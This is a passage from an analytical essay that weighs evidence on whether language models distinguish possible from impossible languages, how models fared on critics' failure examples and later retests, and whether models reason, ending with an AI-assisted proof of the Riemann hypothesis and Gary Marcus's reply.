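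Swapping neighbouring words made the text harder for GPT-2 to predict in eight of the nine languages. Reversing whole sentences and swapping just the first and third words each did so in only two. Perplexity varied much more from one language to another than between a language and its altered versions. Russian and Italian were harder than every altered version of the other seven languages. Ziv and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 makes no systematic distinction between possible and impossible languages.

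This is the best evidence for the essay's claim, but the count of 28 out of 54 makes it look stronger than it is, because a tiny gap counts as much as a large one. Swapping the first and third words leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so nearly equal curves are unsurprising in that case. Kallini and colleagues trained five networks on each language, and Yang and colleagues trained three. Ziv and colleagues report about 81 hours of computing time for 81 networks at an hour each, which allows for only one network per language.

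The teams also prepared their text differently. Ziv and colleagues divided it at the spaces, so their shuffles moved whole words. Kallini and colleagues used GPT-2's usual tokens, which split "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", so some of their shuffles scattered pieces of words across the sentence. That could account for part of the difficulty their models had. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that such choices might affect the results, but argue, fairly, that a real bias shouldn't be so sensitive to them. That sensitivity also makes it hard to conclude that no bias exists.

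### What counts as impossible

In September 2025, Leivada, Montero and colleagues tested eight existing models on single sentences in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They took sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and replaced the ending with "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". If low probability were a distinctive sign of bad grammar, the models should have given "water cold" the lowest probability. Instead, "cold laptops" got the lowest, and odd but possible endings like "cold tears" got about the same probability as the ungrammatical ones.

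The result fits Hu and colleagues' point that probability also reflects how likely a message is, since people rarely have reason to mention a glass of laptops. It provides little evidence about impossible languages, because the word order in "water cold" is wrong in English but normal in some other languages, such as Spanish.

In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the strongest conclusion from the experiments:

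1. Every learner that is good at some kinds of data must be bad at others, as a mathematical theorem shows.
2. It is therefore no surprise that language models find some impossible languages hard, especially random ones.
3. People cannot learn impossible languages as easily as real ones.
4. A model that learns even some impossible languages as easily as real ones is therefore not an adequate model of human learning.

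They add that a shuffle based on sentence length amounts to many random languages, one for each length. Bolhuis and colleagues agree that a random shuffle has no structure and so isn't a language at all. Both points are fair, so the informative cases are reversals and counted markers, which also have the smallest gaps.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that Bowers and Mitchell misreport the 2024 study as finding only two impossible languages harder than English, when it found all of them harder. The differences did all go in that direction, but several were small, as Bowers and Mitchell say.

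The third step has weaker support. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues taught people real rules of Italian and invented rules that depended on counting words. According to Futrell and Mahowald, the participants learned the impossible rules about as accurately and quickly as the real ones. The standard that Bowers and Mitchell apply to networks would therefore also rule out people as models of human learning.

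Defenders of universal grammar can point to Musso and colleagues' brain scans of the participants, in which Broca's area, a region involved in grammar, responded differently to the two kinds of rule. People may have learned the invented rules as a puzzle, using other abilities. Hunter also allows for this, and says that what matters is whether people handle the two kinds of rule differently.

But if people can learn an unnatural rule quickly by other means, a network's quick learning can't show that it lacks a human-like bias. Researchers would have to look at how it learned. Kallini and colleagues did so, and their result slightly favours the sceptics. They swapped internal representations between sentences with singular and plural subjects to trace how the networks kept track of the subject until the marker was due. The networks trained on counted markers worked in much the same way as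 the one trained on the natural version, although that one learned the task sooner. The researchers found nothing like the different brain responses seen in people. The comparison is loose, though, because each network learned only one version and so had no opportunity to treat the two differently.

Nobody can run the most relevant experiment, raising children on an impossible language, and the substitutes are limited. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes one from the early 1990s, in which researchers taught an invented language called Epun to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages. *Language Re-generation* (2026) notes that this study involved only one person and that few of the theoretical claims about impossible languages have been tested systematically. It is doubtful that even completely reversing the word order makes a language impossible, because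 reversal mirrors the structure of a sentence without breaking up any phrases, though it often puts pronouns before the nouns they refer to.

### Older, newer and larger networks

Most of these experiments used GPT-2 small, so their results may not hold for other networks. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) compared GPT-2 small with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. One of their impossible languages reversed every sentence, and another put "not" at the beginning of sentences with an even number of words and at the end of the others.

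GPT-2 learned ordinary English more easily than reversed English. It also did much better on English than on the "not" language when trained on 10,000 simple sentences, but the difference almost disappeared with the larger BabyLM text. The LSTM learned all the languages about equally well. If these results hold, the essay's evidence was sound for the recurrent networks it came from but misleading about transformers. However, Wang and Ma trained each network only once and caution that their comparisons are merely descriptive. Their large gap for reversed English also conflicts with the small or nonexistent gaps others found.

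Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, tested much larger models and sided with Chomsky. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for each altered language than for its natural counterpart.

| Altered language | GPT-2, 0.1 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Shuffle by sentence length | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
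| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues credit the larger models' size, arguing that they rely more on meaning and less on word order. Their own figures suggest another explanation. For the marker language, most of the improvement had already happened in a model only about four times the size of GPT-2, and making that model 28 times larger added little. Both Qwen models had already been trained on about 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text, so they knew English and had to learn only how to decode the altered version. The experiment shows that a trained model adapts easily to unnatural rules, but not whether a large network starts out without a preference for human languages, because nobody began with an untrained one. Even the largest model still had a substantial gap for shuffles based on sentence length, so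 "equal facility" is not true of it in every case.

### What an answer would settle

The dispute is about whether networks and people share learning biases, and the results so far suggest that they do only in part. GPT-2 has a bias against languages that scatter related words. Its preference for English over reversed text or text with markers placed by counting words is slight at best and varies with the experimental setup. This preference is much weaker than the strict limits that universal grammar is supposed to impose. But the claim that models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" is too strong, at least for languages that shuffle words more drastically.

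Shared biases would matter to linguists because nobody designed transformers specifically for human language. The same architecture works on images and proteins. Xu and colleagues argue that if transformers learn common word orders more easily, people might do so for equally general reasons, and the preference would no longer be evidence of an innate grammar. If the networks lacked the bias, a specifically linguistic explanation would be somewhat more plausible. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, therefore treat mismatches between networks and people as useful evidence. They propose changing the networks, for example by limiting their memory for earlier words, to see which changes make them more like people. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to bias a network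 toward language-like structure before training it on real language.

None of this shows which tasks a model will fail at. A system that learns both English and reversed English can do more than a person who learns only English, so "equal facility" describes an excess of ability. That excess would make the system a poor theory of the human mind, which was the essay's point. Even a reader who fully accepted the claim in 2023 would have had no reason to expect ChatGPT to misunderstand an English sentence, make an arithmetic mistake or write a bad program.

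## The critics' failure examples and what later models did with them

Critics typed questions into the models, got plenty of wrong answers and published the most absurd ones. The claim about impossible languages had given them no reason to expect these errors. Anyone can put the same questions to a later model, so the examples are useful for comparing generations. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalls email exchanges in which Pinker, Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

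### A teaspoon of grape juice

In August 2020 Marcus and Davis tested whether GPT-3 could continue short everyday stories sensibly. OpenAI had refused to give them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests for them. In the best-known story, "you" pour a little grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a bad cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead."

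Marcus and Davis (2020) list all 157 of their GPT-3 runs in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They used about 80 prompts and ran most of them twice, once always taking the most probable continuation and once allowing some randomness. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

They also gave GPT-3 the juice story with bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant in place of the grape juice. With randomness turned off, the drinker ended up in hospital all three times. GPT-3 seems to have continued the story as a poisoning whatever was in the glass. This comparison works much like a minimal pair, so it is good evidence that an important detail had too little effect on GPT-3's output, whereas a single absurd answer could be an accident.

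The totals are much less useful because Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be difficult. They had also tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded the ones it handled well without recording how many. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and urged researchers not to use the collection to measure progress.

People used it that way anyway, and eventually Marcus and Davis did too. Alexander was the first, giving six of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 in 2022 and scoring it 4.5 out of 6 in the post *My Bet*. That version also correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed when Marcus tried them in early 2020. Marcus and Davis then ran almost their whole set on the newer version, once per prompt. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus 2022) reports 40 successes, 32 failures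 and 8 flawed answers, so the success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 percent. In March 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, one user gave it all 15 prompts from Alexander's post and reported that it answered them all correctly.

The table follows seven of those 15 prompts from model to model, along with a sum about frogs from Marcus and Davis's set.

| Prompt | Early answer | Newer GPT-3, 2022 | GPT-4, 2023 |
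|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | GPT-2: five trophies | Three | Right |
| Someone from Mykonos speaks fluent … | GPT-2: Creole | Greek | Right |
| Keys left in a pub are now … | GPT-2: on an "old genie" in England | In my purse (wrong) | Right |
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | GPT-3: the drinker dies | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste | Right |
| A dinner table wider than the doorway | GPT-3: saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table | Right |
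| A lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | GPT-3: wears the bathing suit to court | Wears it, but prepares an excuse (half right) | Right |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | GPT-3: wanders off to a cremation association | The ash makes it bitter | Right |
| Six frogs on a log, two leave, three join | GPT-3: seven (right) | Five (wrong) | Not among the 15 |

The frog example supports Davis's objection to retesting only past failures, and Davis and Marcus's own records show that the problem is more serious. The original GPT-3 had already passed the dinner table and lemonade prompts in 2020 at the other setting, and these were two of the four that Alexander counted as clearly solved. A model that gives a good answer half the time will seem to improve if someone retests only the prompts it happened to fail.

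Davis and Marcus's comparison, on the other hand, probably understates the improvement. In 2020 they didn't penalize GPT-3 for repeating the prompt, but in 2022 they marked answers down for serious faults of style. They failed one answer that advised a diner to ask the waiter for a soup spoon, because it added that a fork or a straw might do instead. They acknowledged that the newer version was much less likely to give bizarre answers or go off topic, an improvement that a count of successes doesn't measure.

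### What people did with the same prompts

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of language models, gave several of Marcus's prompts to its workers. The prompt about the lawyer ends with "You decide that you should wear", and six of the 15 workers chose the bathing suit, one hoping to distract the jury from the evidence. When workers completed sentences about growing up in Mykonos, Hamburg or Trenton and speaking a language fluently, a third didn't name the obvious language. One claimed to speak Dothraki, an invented language from *Game of Thrones*. In half of the continuations about the lost keys, the keys were no longer in the pub.

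Surge's workers presumably knew what lawyers wear and were joking. People may finish a story with a joke or a twist as readily as with a sensible answer, so this sort of prompt is a poor test of common sense. Alexander avoided this problem by asking directly where the keys were, and the newer GPT-3 correctly placed them on the table in the bar. Surge went too far in declaring GPT-3 the winner, however, because the workers' jokes don't show that GPT-3 was also joking, and they don't excuse its answer that the grape juice was deadly.

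Alexander also tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, while GPT-3 got 63 percent. One child is weak evidence, but few people would conclude from her mistakes that she had no model of the world.

### Bears, bridges and dead cows

Bender and Koller were fairly generous to GPT-2 when they asked it how to fight off a bear. They tried several pairs of characters, kept the pair that produced the best advice, and printed the first five random completions. One began "Take one stick and punch the bear". GPT-2's responses to this question and to their sum, "Three plus five equals", were good evidence about that model but poor evidence about its successors.

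In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter describes nonsensical questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, put to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. They asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, and it answered toast and fruit. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. Another question, about the world record for walking across the English Channel, was less absurd than intended, because in 2015 a Sudanese refugee walked nearly all the way across through the Channel Tunnel.

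*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* describes a retest in which GPT-3 was instructed to answer "yo be real" to any nonsense question, and a coin toss decided whether each question was nonsense or real. GPT-3 reliably told them apart.

One reader objected that the warning made the task far easier. Suppose GPT-3 should call a question nonsense only when there is at least an 80 percent chance that it is. If a third of the questions are nonsense, it needs clues that are 8 times as common in nonsense as in sensible questions. Mentioning both a president and prime numbers might be enough. If only one question in 10,000 is nonsense, the reader's guess for ordinary text, the clues must be about 40,000 times as common. Another reader found that GPT-3 also answered "yo be real" when asked about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents, as if any question it couldn't answer were nonsense.

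These objections seem right. The retest showed that GPT-3 had some ability to detect nonsense, but not that it would do so without a warning. But when ChatGPT came out later in 2022, another reader reported that it handled all of Hofstadter's examples without one. Training it to respond helpfully had probably made much of the difference, since training a model only to continue text does little to make it challenge a question.

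The same weakness affects the example of Sally's dead cow. Most of the prompts about the cow in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022) ask when it will be alive again, which assumes that it will be. When Davis asked whether the cow would ever be alive again, GPT-3 answered no. Going along with a false assumption is a fault in something people consult for information, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-3 had no concept of death.

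Davis described these examples as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". By 2022 he was confident that GPT-3 would do well on Winograd schemas, and he had left out some experiments with them and continued to look for failures elsewhere. Winograd schemas are pairs of sentences in which a small change alters what a pronoun refers to, as in "The dog chased the cat but it got away" and "The dog chased the cat but it tripped and fell". Davis and two colleagues had proposed them as a test of machine intelligence about ten years earlier, believing that a machine would need common sense to solve them. One user tried each dog-and-cat sentence on GPT-3 five times and reported ten correct answers.

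Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull's 2023 essay contains few retestable sentences besides the one about stubborn John, which ChatGPT soon handled. Someone also seems to have tried their example of the falling apple. Slides on the National Academies website show a GPT model stating that any object released from a person's hand will fall because of gravity, and that without gravity objects would float away. This answer includes everything the essay says an explanation adds to a prediction. A critic could object that the model learned this from textbooks, which is probably true, but most people who can explain why apples fall also learned it from someone else.

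### The llama's bell

The most careful retest of a critic's examples came from a bet about AI-generated images. In 2022 Alexander predicted that the mistakes of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator, would disappear within months. DALL-E 2 usually drew everything in a prompt but combined the parts wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, for example, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. A commenter called Vitor thought it made such mistakes because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly fixing them might take human-level AI.

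They bet $100 on five prompts:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

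Alexander would win the bet if the best image generator on June 1, 2025 could get every detail right for at least three of these prompts, with ten attempts at each. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports the results.

| Date | Image generator | Prompts right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Surge |
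| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

Alexander had given Imagen three points and declared victory after only three months. Readers protested, and Edwin Chen of Surge asked the company's professional labellers to judge the pictures. They accepted only the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and later concluded that the judges had been right to reject the early pictures, since the models were partly succeeding by coincidence. GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. This confirmed Alexander's prediction that models would succeed, but it happened much later than he had expected.

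Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality in images, which Alexander's post had implied. He had asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also reported a failure, on a request for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball, reading a newspaper and carrying a raven with a key.

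Marcus is right that success on five prompts doesn't amount to mastery. But Vitor had thought the original mistakes showed that such systems lack something fundamental, and this view fared badly. Marcus's new prompt is also harder than the old ones because it has more figures, several with the wrong number of arms, legs, heads or wheels. The generator has to combine the parts correctly and depart from nearly every picture of a dog or a bicycle in its training data. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

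### What a solved example is worth

Marcus discounts such successes mainly because of contamination. Once a prompt is public, it can end up in the training data, and a company can hire people to produce more examples like it. Some critics suspected OpenAI of hiring people for this purpose in 2022. Mind Matters (2022), a partisan news site, reported the writer Gary Smith's claim that forty contractors were correcting GPT-3's nonsensical answers. Smith had noticed that silly answers suddenly became sensible.

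At least some of those changes may have been luck. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) quotes Smith asking GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. GPT-3 said yes, then asked whether Smith had a TV, then said no, then said yes again. When answers vary this much, a sensible one can easily follow a silly one even if no one intervened.

Contamination is still a serious problem, but it can't easily explain all of the progress. Alexander checked the GPT-2 prompts against similar ones of his own, and the person who tested GPT-4 reworded a couple of prompts and got equally good answers. Marcus found that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene of a scientist balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee, although this wasn't one of the five prompts in the bet. These were informal checks on a few examples. A thorough check would have used many new,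 unpublished prompts.

Most of these tests also ran each prompt only once or twice. Defenders of GPT-3 argued that this was unfair because a model can give a wrong answer even when it has the relevant knowledge. There are endless wrong answers to "What is six plus eight?", so a model that answers 14 three times out of ten must have learned something about addition. This argument works for sums but not for Smith's staircase, where a guess is right half the time. A model that is right only some of the time is also unreliable for anyone who needs the correct answer.

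Alexander complained that critics replace each solved example with a new one. Marcus answered that only the general kind of failure matters, not the particular prompts, which makes sense if errors show that a mechanism is missing. But a determined critic can find mistakes in any imperfect system, so how hard they are to find is more informative than whether they exist. In 2020 Marcus could make GPT-2 fail with a prompt about adding one trophy to two. In 2025 he needed more elaborate requests, though he still found half a dozen failures in less than an hour.

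### What still fails

A fairer method is to choose types of question in advance, write new examples and count the errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions that are easy for people and make a model look ridiculous when it fails. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants.

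On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged only 86 percent. Part of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. Given several chances, the same five models reached 100 percent, so they seldom lacked the ability. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent model, at 92.4 percent. Some others scored far lower, down to 18.6 percent.

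Kelly and colleagues chose their questions partly for difficulty, as Marcus and Davis had done. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

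Later models have less trouble with trick questions in plain text. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions about everyday situations, on which nine people averaged 83.7 percent. Its authors used to state on its website that this was better than every model, including a version of Claude Fable that scored 81.9 percent, but they have crossed that statement out.

Models and people often make different mistakes with pictures. In *HumanVQA* (2026), the eleven strongest models of one common type all correctly answered 18 questions that at least half of the human participants got wrong. Some of those questions may have been unclear, since people often disagreed about the questions they missed and the models got right. Of the 518 questions that at least 85 percent of participants answered correctly, all eleven models solved 261, and nine or more models missed only two. If one missing mechanism caused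 all the models' visual mistakes, nearly all the models should have missed far more of the same questions.

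## Can the models reason, and who was right about how?

Critics often explain language models' mistakes by saying that the models match patterns from their training text and don't reason. This could mean that models will fail on problems unlike any in that text, or that they will succeed but by a process unlike human reasoning. Researchers can test the first claim by giving models new problems, but a correct answer reveals much less about the process.

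### Likely answers are easier

Some of the best evidence of pattern matching comes from researchers who predicted where it would appear. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that base models learn to predict text, which favours likely words. They therefore expected models to do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

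One such task is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". A person who can decode one message by counting back can decode any other the same way. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 percent of messages that hid an ordinary sentence, but only 13 percent of those that hid an unlikely string of words. It also did much better with a shift of 13, which people use online to hide spoilers, than with a shift of 2, which is no harder but about 60 times rarer. When "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

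McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message, and the second is how likely that sentence is in general. Only one sentence fits, so the second factor shouldn't matter, but a network estimates the fit imperfectly. Suppose it estimates that the correct sentence fits five times better than a near miss, while the near miss is 20 times more likely as English. The near miss then comes out four times more probable.

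The pattern also appeared in other tasks. GPT-4 could reverse the order of a list of words 97 percent of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53 percent when it was not. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, and explicitly did not claim that models can't do them. Their prompts were simple and didn't ask for intermediate steps. The claim still held after reasoning models arrived. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1. o1 did far better on unusual tasks, such as forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, which it got right 99.9 percent of the time. But its accuracy on ciphers still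 ranged from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely.

People also misread rare words as common ones, so this sensitivity doesn't prove that the models' process is entirely unlike ours. But someone who knew the rule and had a pencil would be unlikely to do so much worse on unusual sentences. McCoy and colleagues suggested that giving models a way to run code might help. Agents can now do this, and a few lines of code can decode any shift cipher.

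### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, a team at Apple made a stronger claim in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually larger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

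Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks, but the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they wrote fewer intermediate steps, although they had room for more. Including the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Claude also failed a much shorter puzzle, in which three actors and their agents must cross a river in 11 trips without leaving any actor with a rival agent. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that large river puzzles were rare in the training data, an explanation that fits McCoy and colleagues' findings.

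*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, found a serious mistake in the Apple paper. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing cases that can't be solved. The revised version of the Apple paper leaves these cases out.

Lawsen also blamed limits on output. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for 15 disks would need more than 320,000 tokens, about five times the limit. But the solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen argued that models sometimes stop early to save space, and some did write that they were doing this. This can't be the whole explanation either, because with eight disks the models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 moves. In preliminary tests, several models could write a program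 that solved 15 disks, but such programs are probably in their training data.

A simpler explanation is that small errors accumulate. If a solver gets each move right with probability *p*, its chance of completing *L* moves without an error is *p* to the power *L*. The table shows how this affects a solver that understands the procedure but occasionally makes a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution, 99% accuracy per move | Chance of a perfect solution, 99.9% accuracy per move |
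|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A sudden collapse is therefore poor evidence that a model can't reason. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) treat it as a sign of pattern matching because they assume a genuine reasoner would get worse gradually, yet they give the same formula themselves. Their results do show that the problem persisted in models newer than those of early 2025. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and still found sharp drops beyond a certain size.

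Accumulated slips don't explain everything. Claude's drop from near-perfect scores at five disks was steeper than a constant error rate would produce, and it sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. Mistakes may become more likely as the model has to keep track of more text. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still stumbled at around eight disks.

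Gemini did much better on the river-crossing puzzles. It easily solved the small puzzles with a boat for two, the type Claude had failed, and it solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four. The large puzzles are easier than they sound, because two pairs can repeatedly cross together and send one pair back with the boat. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

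Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, found a way around the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. Their system asks a model for one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt, and repeats the question until one answer leads by a set number of votes. If each vote is right 99 percent of the time and there is one wrong alternative, a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong move in a million, and a lead of four about one in 100 million. Using fairly small models without reasoning training, the system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. This suggests that the models could reliably work out the next move, and that the long solutions failed mainly because nothing caught their mistakes. It isn't evidence that the models could plan, because people had divided the task into single moves beforehand.

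Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, reached a similar conclusion using Chomsky's ranking of formal languages. An easy question might be whether "aaabbb" is a run of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. Accuracy fell as the languages became more complex. Extra computation kept helping, with no hard ceiling, but making the models reliable would have taken an impractical amount. Critics were right that models are bad at carrying out long, exact procedures unaided, but they had much less reason to conclude that models can't reason.

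### Problems nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematical problems are a better test of the prediction that models will fail on anything new, since there is no answer to memorize. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes six months of rapid progress. In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In October the company released 706 significant results at once. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that AI also helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in algebra.

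On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been working on a proof without AI, but his draft of more than 900 pages was unfinished and took a different approach.

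Alpöge's statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some idea of who did what. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." An older proof of a related theorem depends on counting repeated roots, and ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude considered imitating the effect with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested making the chain √*X* links long, where *X* is the length of the sum under study. Alpöge expected this line alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

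This is very hard to reconcile with the view that models can only repeat or slightly vary what they have seen. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If finding such a connection counts as pattern matching, then so does much of human mathematics.

The proof doesn't show that Claude reasons as people do. Anthropic hasn't released the full logs, so outsiders can't see how many attempts failed or exactly what Alpöge contributed. Some philosophers also doubt that the result counts as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can understand and share, and that the new one has given them no insight. This is a reasonable complaint about what mathematicians want from proofs, but a weak objection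 to Claude's reasoning, because a step can be valid before anyone understands it.

### Marcus's reply

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought that people were misreading it. He pointed out that a brilliant mathematician had guided the work for months and that current AI couldn't have done it alone. He added that the proof was the equivalent of 250,000 pages and that, as far as he had heard, it had introduced no new techniques.

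Marcus is right that Alpöge's guidance mattered, and an earlier attempt offers some support for his claim that Claude needed it. In August Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude, asked to try the Riemann hypothesis, had failed but had found a new result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". But a failure in August is weak evidence about what a newer model could do in November, and models don't always need this kind of help. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, disproved the unit distance conjecture without a mathematician steering it. *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (Neuroskeptic, 2026), a neuroscientist's blog post, says AI agents have also recently produced several serious proofs with no human input.

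The complaints about length and novelty were premature. Three days after Marcus's post, a version appeared with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge's statement describes some of the ideas as new, though Williams thinks it is too early to tell how useful they will be elsewhere.

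Marcus also compared the proof to the victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he called "an absolutely amazing use of brute force in a special-purpose way". Deep Blue didn't lead to much outside chess, and he suspects the same will be true of Alpöge's methods. The comparison is only partly apt, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that also writes software and answers questions about history. Deep Blue also succeeded through hand-written rules and search, so its narrowness is an awkward example for Marcus, who wants more classical AI.

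The comparison is more persuasive as a warning that mathematics, like chess, might suit machines unusually well. Williams also takes this possibility seriously, and imagines models that can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

### Does Lean vindicate the symbolic view?

Marcus also stressed how much the work depended on Lean, which he calls a "symbolic AI solving system", and on its library, mathlib. Mathlib contains more than two million lines of mathematics, written by hundreds or perhaps thousands of people over several years. Like AlphaProof before it, the proof looks like a success for his recommendation to combine neural networks with rule-based programs.

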